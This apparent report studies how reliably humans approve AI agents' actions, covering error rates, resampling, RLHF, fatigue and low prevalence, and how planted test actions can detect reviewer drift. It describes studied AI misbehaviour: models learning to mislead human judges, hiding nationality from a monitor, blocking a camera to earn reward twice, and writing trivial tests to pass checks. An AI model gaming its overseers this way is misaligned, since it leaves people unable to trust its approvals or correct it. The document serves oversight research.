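A reviewer has more chances to make a mistake on a longer list. If none of the proposals is acceptable and b is 0.3, the reviewer approves at least one of five 83% of the time and at least one of ten 97% of the time, assuming independent errors. The 70% catch rate for a single action therefore greatly overstates how reliably the reviewer screens a list.

A higher threshold can offset the added risk of a longer list, but it also rejects more acceptable actions. To keep the chance of approving anything on a list of ten unacceptable proposals at 5%, the reviewer may approve each one only about 0.5% of the time. In the running example, that requires a threshold of 2.57, which lowers the chance of approving an acceptable action from 90% to about 22%. With one proposal instead of ten, a 5% limit would still allow 56% of acceptable actions to run. Asking the agent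 for a shorter list is therefore often better than raising the threshold.

Choosing the best option is also a different skill from noticing that every option is bad. Zhong, Li and Lai (September 2026) tested this in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* on Jev, the decision model from Brom's audit. They gave it 100 short calculations, such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with three possible answers and a "None" option. When the right answer was on the list, Jev picked it 99% of the time. When all three answers were wrong, it chose "None" only 7% of the time.

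Jev could do the arithmetic. When Zhong and colleagues used its built-in true-or-false question to check each answer separately, it rejected all three wrong answers in 99% of cases. When they supplied the result of the calculation, it rejected every bad list. Jev also had no trouble with lists about refund policies or logical eligibility.

The researchers used 20 other problems to choose a threshold for the probability of "None". Rejecting the list whenever that probability was at least 3% raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% and lowered correct choices only from 99% to 97%. For purchase totals, the same approach raised correct rejections from 24% to 79% but lowered correct choices more, from 94% to 86%.

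The experiment tested one model, Jev, on artificial problems, and human reviewers may do better or worse. A second model, which could reason step by step, rejected every bad arithmetic list. Auditors can still usefully copy the design by planting lists that contain no acceptable action, then comparing how often reviewers refuse when they see the list at once with how often they refuse when they judge each proposal alone.

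### Asking for new proposals until one passes

An agent that makes a new proposal after every refusal creates the same problem over time. If 10% of its proposals are acceptable, then of every 100 proposals, the reviewer in the running example approves 9 acceptable ones and 27 unacceptable ones. The first approved proposal is therefore unacceptable 75% of the time.

More attempts don't change that proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for it. If p is the share of proposals that are acceptable and s = p × a + (1 − p) × b is the overall approval rate, then after up to N proposals

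probability that an acceptable action runs = (p × a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With p = 0.1, the chance that an acceptable action runs rises from 9% after one proposal to 25% after ten, while the chance that an unacceptable action runs rises from 27% to 74%. Picking at random among the approved proposals gives the same results as running the first approved one.

The same limit appears in work on AI-written code, where unit tests (short automatic checks) take the place of a reviewer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why a weak model may not match a strong one by rewriting its code until the tests pass, if the tests sometimes pass faulty code. The researchers let models write up to 200 programs per problem, accepted the first to pass a basic set of tests, and judged it with a much larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker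 models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no charge for computing, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

Later attempts were riskier because the easy problems passed early, leaving the hard ones. The same can happen with approvals. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and 90% of its proposals are acceptable on the easy tasks but only 5% on the hard ones. A first proposal that the reviewer approves is unacceptable 27% of the time, while a third proposal approved after two refusals is unacceptable 76% of the time. A rule can allow for this by raising the threshold after each refusal or by limiting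 the number of attempts, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it stops after three refusals in a row.

Iyengar extended this work to agents and to other kinds of checker. In tests of simple programs, faulty code was more likely to pass if it came from a stronger model. Of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, 1.5% passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding that, among programs that pass, weaker models' code is worse, because stronger models write far fewer faulty programs. For approvals, it suggests that upgrading an agent could lower the base rate of unacceptable actions while raising b.

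For 16 of 19 scoring models, a stronger model's wrong answers to mathematics problems passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This remedy requires graded scores, because pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust.

Choosing the action with the highest score, instead of the first one that passes the threshold, can raise the limit on the chance of a good choice, but only as far as the highest rating is reliable. As the list grows, that chance approaches the share of acceptable actions among those given the highest possible rating. When 10% of proposals are acceptable, that share is 67% for the reviewer on the five-point scale. It falls to 31% if the reviewer gives a 5 to one prompt in ten without reading it.

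Results on real tasks were mixed. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, while approval by language-model judges was right about 81% of the time at best. On a set of hard science questions, choosing the highest score was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge was right 46% to 49% of the time. The safe way to choose between the rules is to test them on a sample with known answers.

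The best threshold also depended on how many attempts were available. With one attempt at a software fix, refusing fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the checker refused a good fix. A lenient threshold was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more. In these results, a wrong fix counts as no worse than no fix. When accepting a wrong proposal does harm, a threshold is needed even for a single proposal.

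### The optimizer's curse

The highest rating on a list is usually too high, even if the reviewer's ratings are accurate on average. The top proposal may be better than the others, but the reviewer is also likely to have overrated it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

In the running example, the reviewer's impressions average 0 for unacceptable actions and 1.81 for acceptable ones. The highest impression in a group of unacceptable actions averages 1.16 for five actions, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The best-looking of twenty unacceptable actions therefore tends to look slightly better than a typical acceptable action.

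The standard correction pulls each rating towards the average:

corrected value = average + reliability × (rating − average)

An action's expected true value is the average rating plus the reliability times the difference between the action's rating and the average. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between actions. The formula is exact if true values and errors are both normally distributed. If usefulness ratings average 6 and half of their variance is noise, an action rated 9 has an expected value of 7.5.

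Applying the same reliability to every proposal leaves their order unchanged, but it can bring the top proposal below the threshold. The order can change when some ratings are less reliable than others. Suppose the proposal rated 9 uses an unfamiliar tool, for which reliability is only 0.25. Its corrected value is 6.75. A familiar proposal rated 8, with a reliability of 0.5, has a corrected value of 7 and should be chosen instead. Without the correction, the rule would favour the proposals the reviewer understands least, because their ratings vary most.

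### Proposals selected to win approval

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's errors as unrelated to how the agent chooses its proposals. The errors become much more dangerous if the agent, or software that filters its ideas, picks the proposals most likely to be approved.

The earlier reviewer always approves the quarter of unacceptable actions that look harmless, and one in fifteen of the rest. If the agent drafts four unacceptable versions of an action and submits one that looks harmless when it can, at least one of the four will look harmless 68% of the time, and b rises from 0.3 to about 0.70. A filter that favours proposals like those people approved before is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

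Training on approvals can have a similar effect. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their judgements, and further training makes well-rated outputs more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the goal as maximising the predicted reward without moving too far from the original model. The mathematical solution multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward.

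Suppose the reward is the reviewer's chance of approving an action, and training makes an action the reviewer always approves ten times more likely relative to one the reviewer never approves. The effect of training depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are random or systematic. In both rows that show results after training, the agent started with 20 unacceptable proposals in 1,000 and the reviewer started with b = 0.3.

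| | Unacceptable proposals per 1,000 | b | False acceptances per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| After training, random mistakes | 5.1 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| After training, a quarter look harmless | 8.6 | 0.76 | 6.5 |

Random approval mistakes slow training but don't push it in the wrong direction, because acceptable actions still get more approvals. If some unacceptable actions reliably look harmless, training mainly removes the ones that reviewers can recognise. The agent then proposes fewer than half as many unacceptable actions, but slightly more unacceptable actions run. An organisation could easily mistake the accompanying rise in the approval rate, from 89% to 90%, for progress.

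### Approval as the agent's goal

Some researchers have proposed relying more heavily on approval, using it instead of rewarding results. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested *approval-directed agents*, which take whatever action they expect their overseer would rate highest. Long-term planning then comes from the overseer's judgement, so the agent has less reason to pursue a goal by means the overseer would reject. But the weakness described above remains, because an agent that searches many actions for the highest expected rating will tend to find those that the overseer overrates.

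*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a related idea into a training method and cites Christiano's proposal as a forerunner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step can earn reward by making a later check easier to pass. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that incentive. Each step earns only its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. That estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards.

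Google DeepMind researchers compared the methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

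The second setting used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewrite alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and a monitor missed this. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

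In the third setting, a simple grid game, Farquhar and colleagues tested noisy approval directly by adding random errors to the overseer's approval. The agent had to push one box into a hole, but it could score twice by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. Heavy noise made the purely short-sighted agent less reliable at its task. Letting the agent consider rewards a few steps ahead restored its performance without making it cheat, but a longer horizon led it to block the camera.

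The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and the agent again learned to pass along nationality. An organisation that trains an agent on approval would therefore have to collect each approval before the outcome is known.

MONA does not help with a single action that fools the reviewer. A coding agent could still write a program that returns the answers the tests expect, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. MONA can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring more suitable.

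### Does training on feedback make people easier to fool?

The most direct measurement is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten computing and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. In this study, b is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

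| Task and source of the reward | b before training | b after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models became barely more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard. Before training, faulty programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed every test the student tried, and the code was harder to read.

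The reviewers of programs started with almost the same b as the reviewer in the running example. If b rose to 0.479 in that example and a stayed at 0.9, the likelihood ratio of a yes would fall from 3 to 1.9. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that an approved action is acceptable would be 92 to 1, down from 147 to 1. A threshold chosen before the training would then be too lenient.

The size of the effect is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time and learned to argue for it.

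When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't rerun the human part. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told Chandna's team that they had deliberately given the reward model limited information, because human judges often lack the full text too.

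On this evidence, the percentages in the table poorly predict the results of a well-run training process. But the dispute makes it clearer that a model judged by someone who can't see the deciding facts is rewarded much more for sounding right than for being right. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded the model for true correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. Many approval screens leave out the deciding facts, as with the hidden upload address, and training on clicks from those screens would carry the same risk.

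Later work supports the general concern with different measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, including unverified claims and true statements that left a false impression. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight produces poor training data and so reinforces itself. To detect such a loop, an organisation has to keep its planted test actions out of the training data, or the agent may learn to avoid only those.

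One possible remedy is to tell the model during training how strict its evaluator is, then request strict behaviour when using it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports that this cut the rate at which a model agreed with false statements from 47.9% to 21.6% on average. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the stated strictness, but in the other three it kept agreeing with false statements much as before. An organisation using this method would need to test each trained version before lowering any threshold.

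## How fatigue and rare bad actions shift the errors

Training can raise b by changing what the agent proposes. But b can also rise while the agent stays the same, because the reviewer gets tired or because bad actions are so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them. Suppose the reviewer in the running example starts approving 60% of unacceptable actions instead of 30%. Planted test actions would show the catch rate falling from 70% to 40%, but not why it fell.

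The reviewer may have become less sensitive, so that good and bad actions look more alike to them. Or they may have become more lenient, seeing the difference as well as before but lowering their criterion for saying yes. A reviewer who clicks yes on some prompts without reading them falls between these two cases. The table shows all three cases for the usual 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | a | b | d′ | Acceptable actions refused | Total approved |
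|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 98 | 888 |
| Less sensitive | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 98 | 894 |
| More lenient | 98% | 60% | 1.81 | 19 | 973 |
| Skips 43% of prompts | 94% | 60% | 1.33 | 56 | 936 |

The original reviewer lets 6 bad actions through, and the other two let through 12 each. The lenient reviewer's approval rate rises from 89% to 97%, which anyone watching the log could see, but the less sensitive reviewer's rate barely changes. A yes from either is weaker evidence that an action is good. At a base rate of 2%, the original reviewer's yes justified running an action for any K up to 147. That limit falls to about 80 for the lenient reviewer and 74 for the less sensitive one.

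Raising the threshold on graded ratings can undo a reviewer's leniency. The lenient reviewer's cut-off moved from 0.52 to −0.25, a shift of 0.78. If all their ratings rose by the same amount, raising the rule's threshold by 0.78 brings a back to 90% and b back to 30%. This works only if the scale has ratings high enough for the raised threshold. On the five-point scale, a rating of 5 would now start at what used to be 1.22, so the rule could no longer apply the two strictest thresholds. With yes-or-no answers, the rule has no threshold to raise.

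When a reviewer becomes less sensitive, bringing b back to 30% means raising the threshold until a falls to 69%, and the rule then refuses 301 good actions instead of 98. At K = 50, the less sensitive reviewer's best threshold gives a loss of 601 units, compared with 363 for the original reviewer's. Skipped prompts are worse still if the reviewer gives them all a 5, because the likelihood ratio of a 5 then drops from 18.6 to 1.5, and no threshold can separate the careful 5s from the careless ones.

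### Rules that count several approvals

The same decline does proportionally more damage to most rules that rely on several approvals. The next table shows the case where every reviewer's b has risen to 0.6, reviewers still err independently, and nobody has updated the rule.

| Rule | False acceptances at b = 0.3 | False acceptances at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Two of two | 1.8 | 7.2 |
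| Two of three | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Four of five | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Sequential, 1% and 5% | 0.1 | 6.4 |

The two-of-three rule now does worse than a single reviewer, because each reviewer approves more than half of the bad actions. The sequential test has the largest relative increase because it still scores every response as if b were 0.3. For a bad action, the score now falls by an average of only 0.12 per response, compared with 1.03 before, so it drifts for longer and often reaches the upper bound by chance.

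Wald's approximation, which ignores overshoot, gives the size of the effect. Find the positive number h for which

0.6 × 3^h + 0.4 × 7^(−h) = 1

The solution is about 0.11. With an upper bound of 4.55 and a lower bound of −2.99, the probability that an unacceptable action runs is

(1 − e^(−2.99h)) / (e^(4.55h) − e^(−2.99h)) ≈ 0.30

An exact calculation that counts every possible series of responses shows that the test lets through 31.8% of bad actions, compared with 0.6% when b really is 0.3. The test was designed to let through at most about 1%. It also takes an average of 8.8 responses per bad action instead of 3.9.

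Recalculating the scores with b = 0.6 restores the error limits but makes the test slower. The less sensitive reviewers would have to give 12 straight approvals instead of five. The lenient reviewers would have to give 10, though a single refusal at the start would stop the action, because they now refuse so few good actions. An organisation that can't keep updating b should use the value measured at the end of long sessions, when reviewers perform worst.

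### Watching for a long time

Psychologists have studied declining attention since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its hand. People detected fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed, much of it a dispute over whether watchers lose sensitivity or change their criterion.

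In these studies, a "conservative" watcher is one who has become reluctant to report a target. If the target is a bad action, a conservative watcher corresponds to a lenient reviewer, who refuses less often.

Reviews in the 1970s favoured a shift in the criterion as the explanation. The signal-detection pioneer John Swets concluded that watchers consistently became more reluctant to report targets, and that their sensitivity often didn't fall at all, or fell by around 20% when it did. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity declined in the great majority of them, with an average standardised effect of 0.71.

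That average came mostly from tasks unlike reading permission prompts. According to Klein and Feltmate, See and colleagues classified tasks by pace and by whether people judged a physical feature, such as brightness, or a symbol, such as a digit. Only four conditions combined symbols with a slow pace. One showed no decline in sensitivity, and the other three averaged 0.78.

Later critics argued that the measured loss of sensitivity could be an artefact. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a stricter criterion for reporting targets should reduce both correct detections and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity reduces detections and raises false alarms. But if people make almost no false alarms to begin with, that number can barely fall. Only the detections fall noticeably, and the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened.

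Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream also contained occasional lures, names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers analysed all the words, but only the criterion changed when they analysed just the targets and lures.

Other researchers have objected that this critique ignored much of the earlier evidence, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject the loss of sensitivity altogether. One experiment with targets of graded difficulty found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when researchers applied the same analysis to a large earlier study, they attributed its apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses instead. On present evidence, an organisation should expect its reviewers' criterion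 to drift and their lapses to increase. A loss of sensitivity is possible but unproven.

Fatigue doesn't always make people more lenient. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. The share of cancer-free images they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. For approvals, the equivalent is that *a* falls and the reviewer refuses more good actions as the morning goes on.

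### Searching for something rare

Even a fully rested reviewer can also miss bad actions because they seldom see one. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers have since shown the same effect.

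Approving agents' actions is more like the tasks in this research than like a vigilance task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals that a person can miss by looking away, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays up until somebody answers it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, with a standardised shift in criterion of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. As far as the data could show, professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

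The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. The figure of 1.80 is measured relative to the variation in the experiments' results, so it can't be added to the reviewer's cut-off in the running example. For an approval rule, the direction of the shift is what matters, and the rarity of bad actions should make reviewers more lenient without making good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

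Some of that leniency is reasonable. When bad actions become rarer, any given action is more likely to be acceptable, so a reviewer who counts all errors equally should approve more. But this becomes a problem when one false acceptance does as much harm as 50 false rejections, because the reviewer is adjusting for how often bad actions occur but not for how much damage they do.

Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. They think this happens because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users who approve agents' actions get similar feedback, because almost every time they click yes, nothing goes wrong. This parallel is an inference, since people in the experiments learned the correct answer, whereas a harmful action can go unnoticed for weeks.

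Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes drift the other way, and start to include milder cases in a category when clear examples become rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a dangerous command might begin to refuse slightly unusual ones. This reversal does not occur reliably in visual search, which is a reason to keep measuring a as well as b.

In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, more than a third of the actions were bad. Bad actions are rarer in everyday work, so reviewers there will probably catch a smaller share of them than the experiments measured.

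### Warnings, drug alerts and parole hearings

People who see the same warning repeatedly respond to it less, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they viewed security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing of a warning, but dropped less if the warning kept changing its appearance. This suggests that part of the decline happens before any decision, when people stop looking properly, which in this report's terms is more a skipped prompt than a change of criterion.

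People may tire of one kind of prompt and still take another seriously. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but only around a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. An override rate, like the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, can't show how many overrides were careless, because many of the alerts are irrelevant to the patient.

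*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more, especially when the same alerts recurred for the same patient. It found no sign that a new alert became less effective simply over time. If approvals work the same way, removing repeated prompts would help more than giving reviewers a rest, but no experiment on coding agents has compared the two.

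The best-known study of tired decision-makers, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice, which is to leave the prisoner where they are.

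Critics dispute that explanation. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last before a break. Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that scheduling could also produce a decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Fatigue may still have some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

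An approval log has the same weakness, because an agent may do its routine reading at the start of a task and make its riskier changes at the end. A trend in approvals of ordinary actions over a session could therefore reflect changes in the work rather than in the reviewer. Planting test actions at random positions removes this problem.

If tired people do fall back on the easiest choice, the effect of fatigue depends on which choice that is. The judges in the parole study became harsher, but their easiest choice was refusal. Someone who wants the agent to get on with the job will find approval easiest, so the study's result would imply more false acceptances when that user is tired.

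### Evidence from approval prompts

Direct evidence on agents' permission prompts is more limited. Anthropic found that testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% in this setting, but this doesn't show which mechanisms caused the decline, because Anthropic gives no approval rates for harmless prompts by position in the session.

The testers' approval rates for harmless prompts would help show whether they became more lenient or less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose they approved 97% of harmless prompts early on, as ordinary users do. If they only became more lenient, they would approve about 99.5% by the end. If they only became less sensitive and kept approving 97%, d′ would have fallen from about 0.93 to 0.24. Out of 500 harmless prompts seen late, they would refuse 2 or 3 in the first case and 15 in the second. The gap is small because testers who refuse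 almost nothing have little room to refuse less, a floor effect that also limits the vigilance studies.

A timed browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands provides weaker evidence on a larger scale. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 of the players' decisions. In sessions of every length, players got better over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. The game's author notes that the rise may come from players rushing as time runs out. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. The analysis by position covers only the threats, so it has the same gap as Anthropic's study.

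Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when under pressure to deliver. These accounts fit people skipping reviews better than people becoming worse at telling good actions from bad ones, although people may not know why their own attention fails. Users can also avoid some prompts by changing their settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking.

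Sensitivity could also decline over months through a loss of skill that a night's sleep would not reverse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it, so a programmer who now seldom writes code may find a dangerous change harder to recognise. Their evidence comes mainly from other uses of AI and automation.

### Detecting drift

Airport security already uses a version of the planted-action method. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

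A monthly average can take a long time to reveal a sudden change. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, responds sooner because it adds up the evidence after each planted action. It is closely related to Wald's test. To detect a rise in b from 0.3 to 0.6:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. When the reviewer approves a planted action, add ln(0.6 / 0.3), or 0.69.
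3. When the reviewer refuses one, subtract 0.56, which is the size of ln(0.4 / 0.7), but never let the score go below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit.

Rounding both steps to 1 gives a chart that a team lead could keep on paper. The averages below are exact for the rounded chart when it starts from zero.

| Alarm limit | Planted actions between false alarms (b = 0.3) | Planted actions until the alarm (b = 0.6) |
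|---|---|---|
| 4 | 115 | 12 |
| 5 | 286 | 16 |
| 6 | 687 | 21 |

With a limit of 5 and one planted action in every 50 prompts, the alarm takes about 800 prompts to sound. About 16 real bad actions would arrive in that time, and the reviewer would approve about 10 of them instead of 5. A chart for one person can therefore detect a lasting change but not a lapse that lasts one afternoon. Combining the results of 20 similar reviewers would cut the delay to about 40 prompts each, though it would hide one careless person among 19 careful ones. To detect a decline within sessions, the team can keep separate charts for early and late planted actions.

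The chart shows that b has risen but not why. To find the cause, the organisation also needs to plant harmless actions that look alarming, like the lures in Thomson and colleagues' experiment. scalex.dev reports that players blocked a command to clear a folder of build files 45% of the time, although developers run it routinely. Reviewers refuse such actions often enough that a drop would be visible. If the reviewer refuses fewer dangerous actions and fewer of these lookalikes, they have probably become more lenient or stopped reading. If they refuse fewer dangerous actions but as many lookalikes as before, or more, they have probably lost sensitivity.

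Response times are easy to record but harder to interpret. In vigilance experiments, people respond to targets more slowly as their attention fades. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets get faster at deciding that nothing is there. Approving prompts is more like searching for rare targets, so faster approvals are a reason to check the results of the latest planted tests. They don't prove carelessness, because people also get faster as they learn. An approval given too quickly for anyone to have read the command is stronger evidence of carelessness.

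A few researchers have built systems that adapt as an expert's performance changes. Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's most recent verified answer when deciding whether to consult them again. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a curve in which the expert warms up, peaks and then declines with the number of cases handled. Both report better results than systems that assume the expert's performance stays constant, but both simulated the tired experts. Recent correctness would also be a poor guide for approvals, since someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time in the running example, so the system would have to rely on planted actions.

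Simple attention checks are not enough to detect a decline in accuracy. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its official checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Planted actions that are too obvious will also fail to detect a decline.

### Breaks, rotation and planted actions as a remedy

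The evidence for breaks comes mainly from laboratory studies of vigilance. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In another early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. The participants in these experiments watched a display continuously. Someone who answers a prompt every few minutes between other tasks already gets interruptions, so extra breaks may help less.

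Breaks also can't make a reviewer better than they were at the start. If Anthropic's testers had stayed as careful as they were early on, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. With 20 bad actions, that would lower false acceptances from 17.3 to 16.6. Shorter sessions help much more when a reviewer starts with a catch rate of 70% and loses half of it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, based on argument rather than a trial. But a reviewer who rotates in doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and so may be less sensitive than the tired reviewer they replace. Rotation should therefore work best between tasks, and where each action can be judged on its own.

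Rest should do little to reduce misses caused by rarity, because a rested reviewer still expects nearly every action to be fine. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried without success, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

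Becker and colleagues instead spread the extra targets out. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in blocks of 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test trials that always contained a T, followed by feedback, made students more likely to find the ordinary targets. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on the kind of target. When students searched for two different letters, they improved more at finding the one that appeared more often in the test trials.

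For approvals, this suggests that planted actions could improve the catch rate as well as measure it, but mainly for the kinds of harm they imitate. A reviewer who often sees planted file deletions may get no better at noticing a leaked password. A catch rate measured while planted actions are frequent also may not last once they become rare, so the safest course is to keep planting them at the same frequency for as long as the decision rule uses that measurement.

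Feedback can also shift reviewers' errors. Mackworth's watchers did better when told how they were doing, but in the rare-target studies, feedback after every trial made people more reluctant to report a target. The difference may depend on what the feedback emphasises. In a mammogram-reading experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too quick to report cancer. A reasonable approach for approvals is to tell reviewers promptly about each planted action they approved, without congratulating them on every routine approval. Nobody has yet tested this on people supervising agents.

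## Making each approval more informative

Rest mostly restores a reviewer's usual standard, and a stricter threshold reduces mistaken approvals but increases mistaken rejections. Reducing both kinds of error requires a larger d′, which means making good and bad actions look more different to the reviewer.

If a better approval screen raises d′ from 1.81 to 2.5, acceptable actions are centred on 2.5 and unacceptable ones are still centred on 0.

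| Reviewer | Cut-off | False acceptances | Acceptable actions refused | Cost at K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ = 1.81) | 0.52 | 6.0 | 98 | 398 |
| Stricter (d′ = 1.81) | 0.90 | 3.7 | 180 | 363 |
| Better informed (d′ = 2.5) | 0.90 | 3.7 | 54 | 237 |

A stricter cut-off prevents about 2 false acceptances but adds 82 rejections of good actions. The better-informed reviewer prevents just as many false acceptances and rejects 44 fewer good actions than the original reviewer. Moving this reviewer's cut-off to 1.26, the best value for K = 50, would lower false acceptances further, to 2.1, but raise false rejections to 105.

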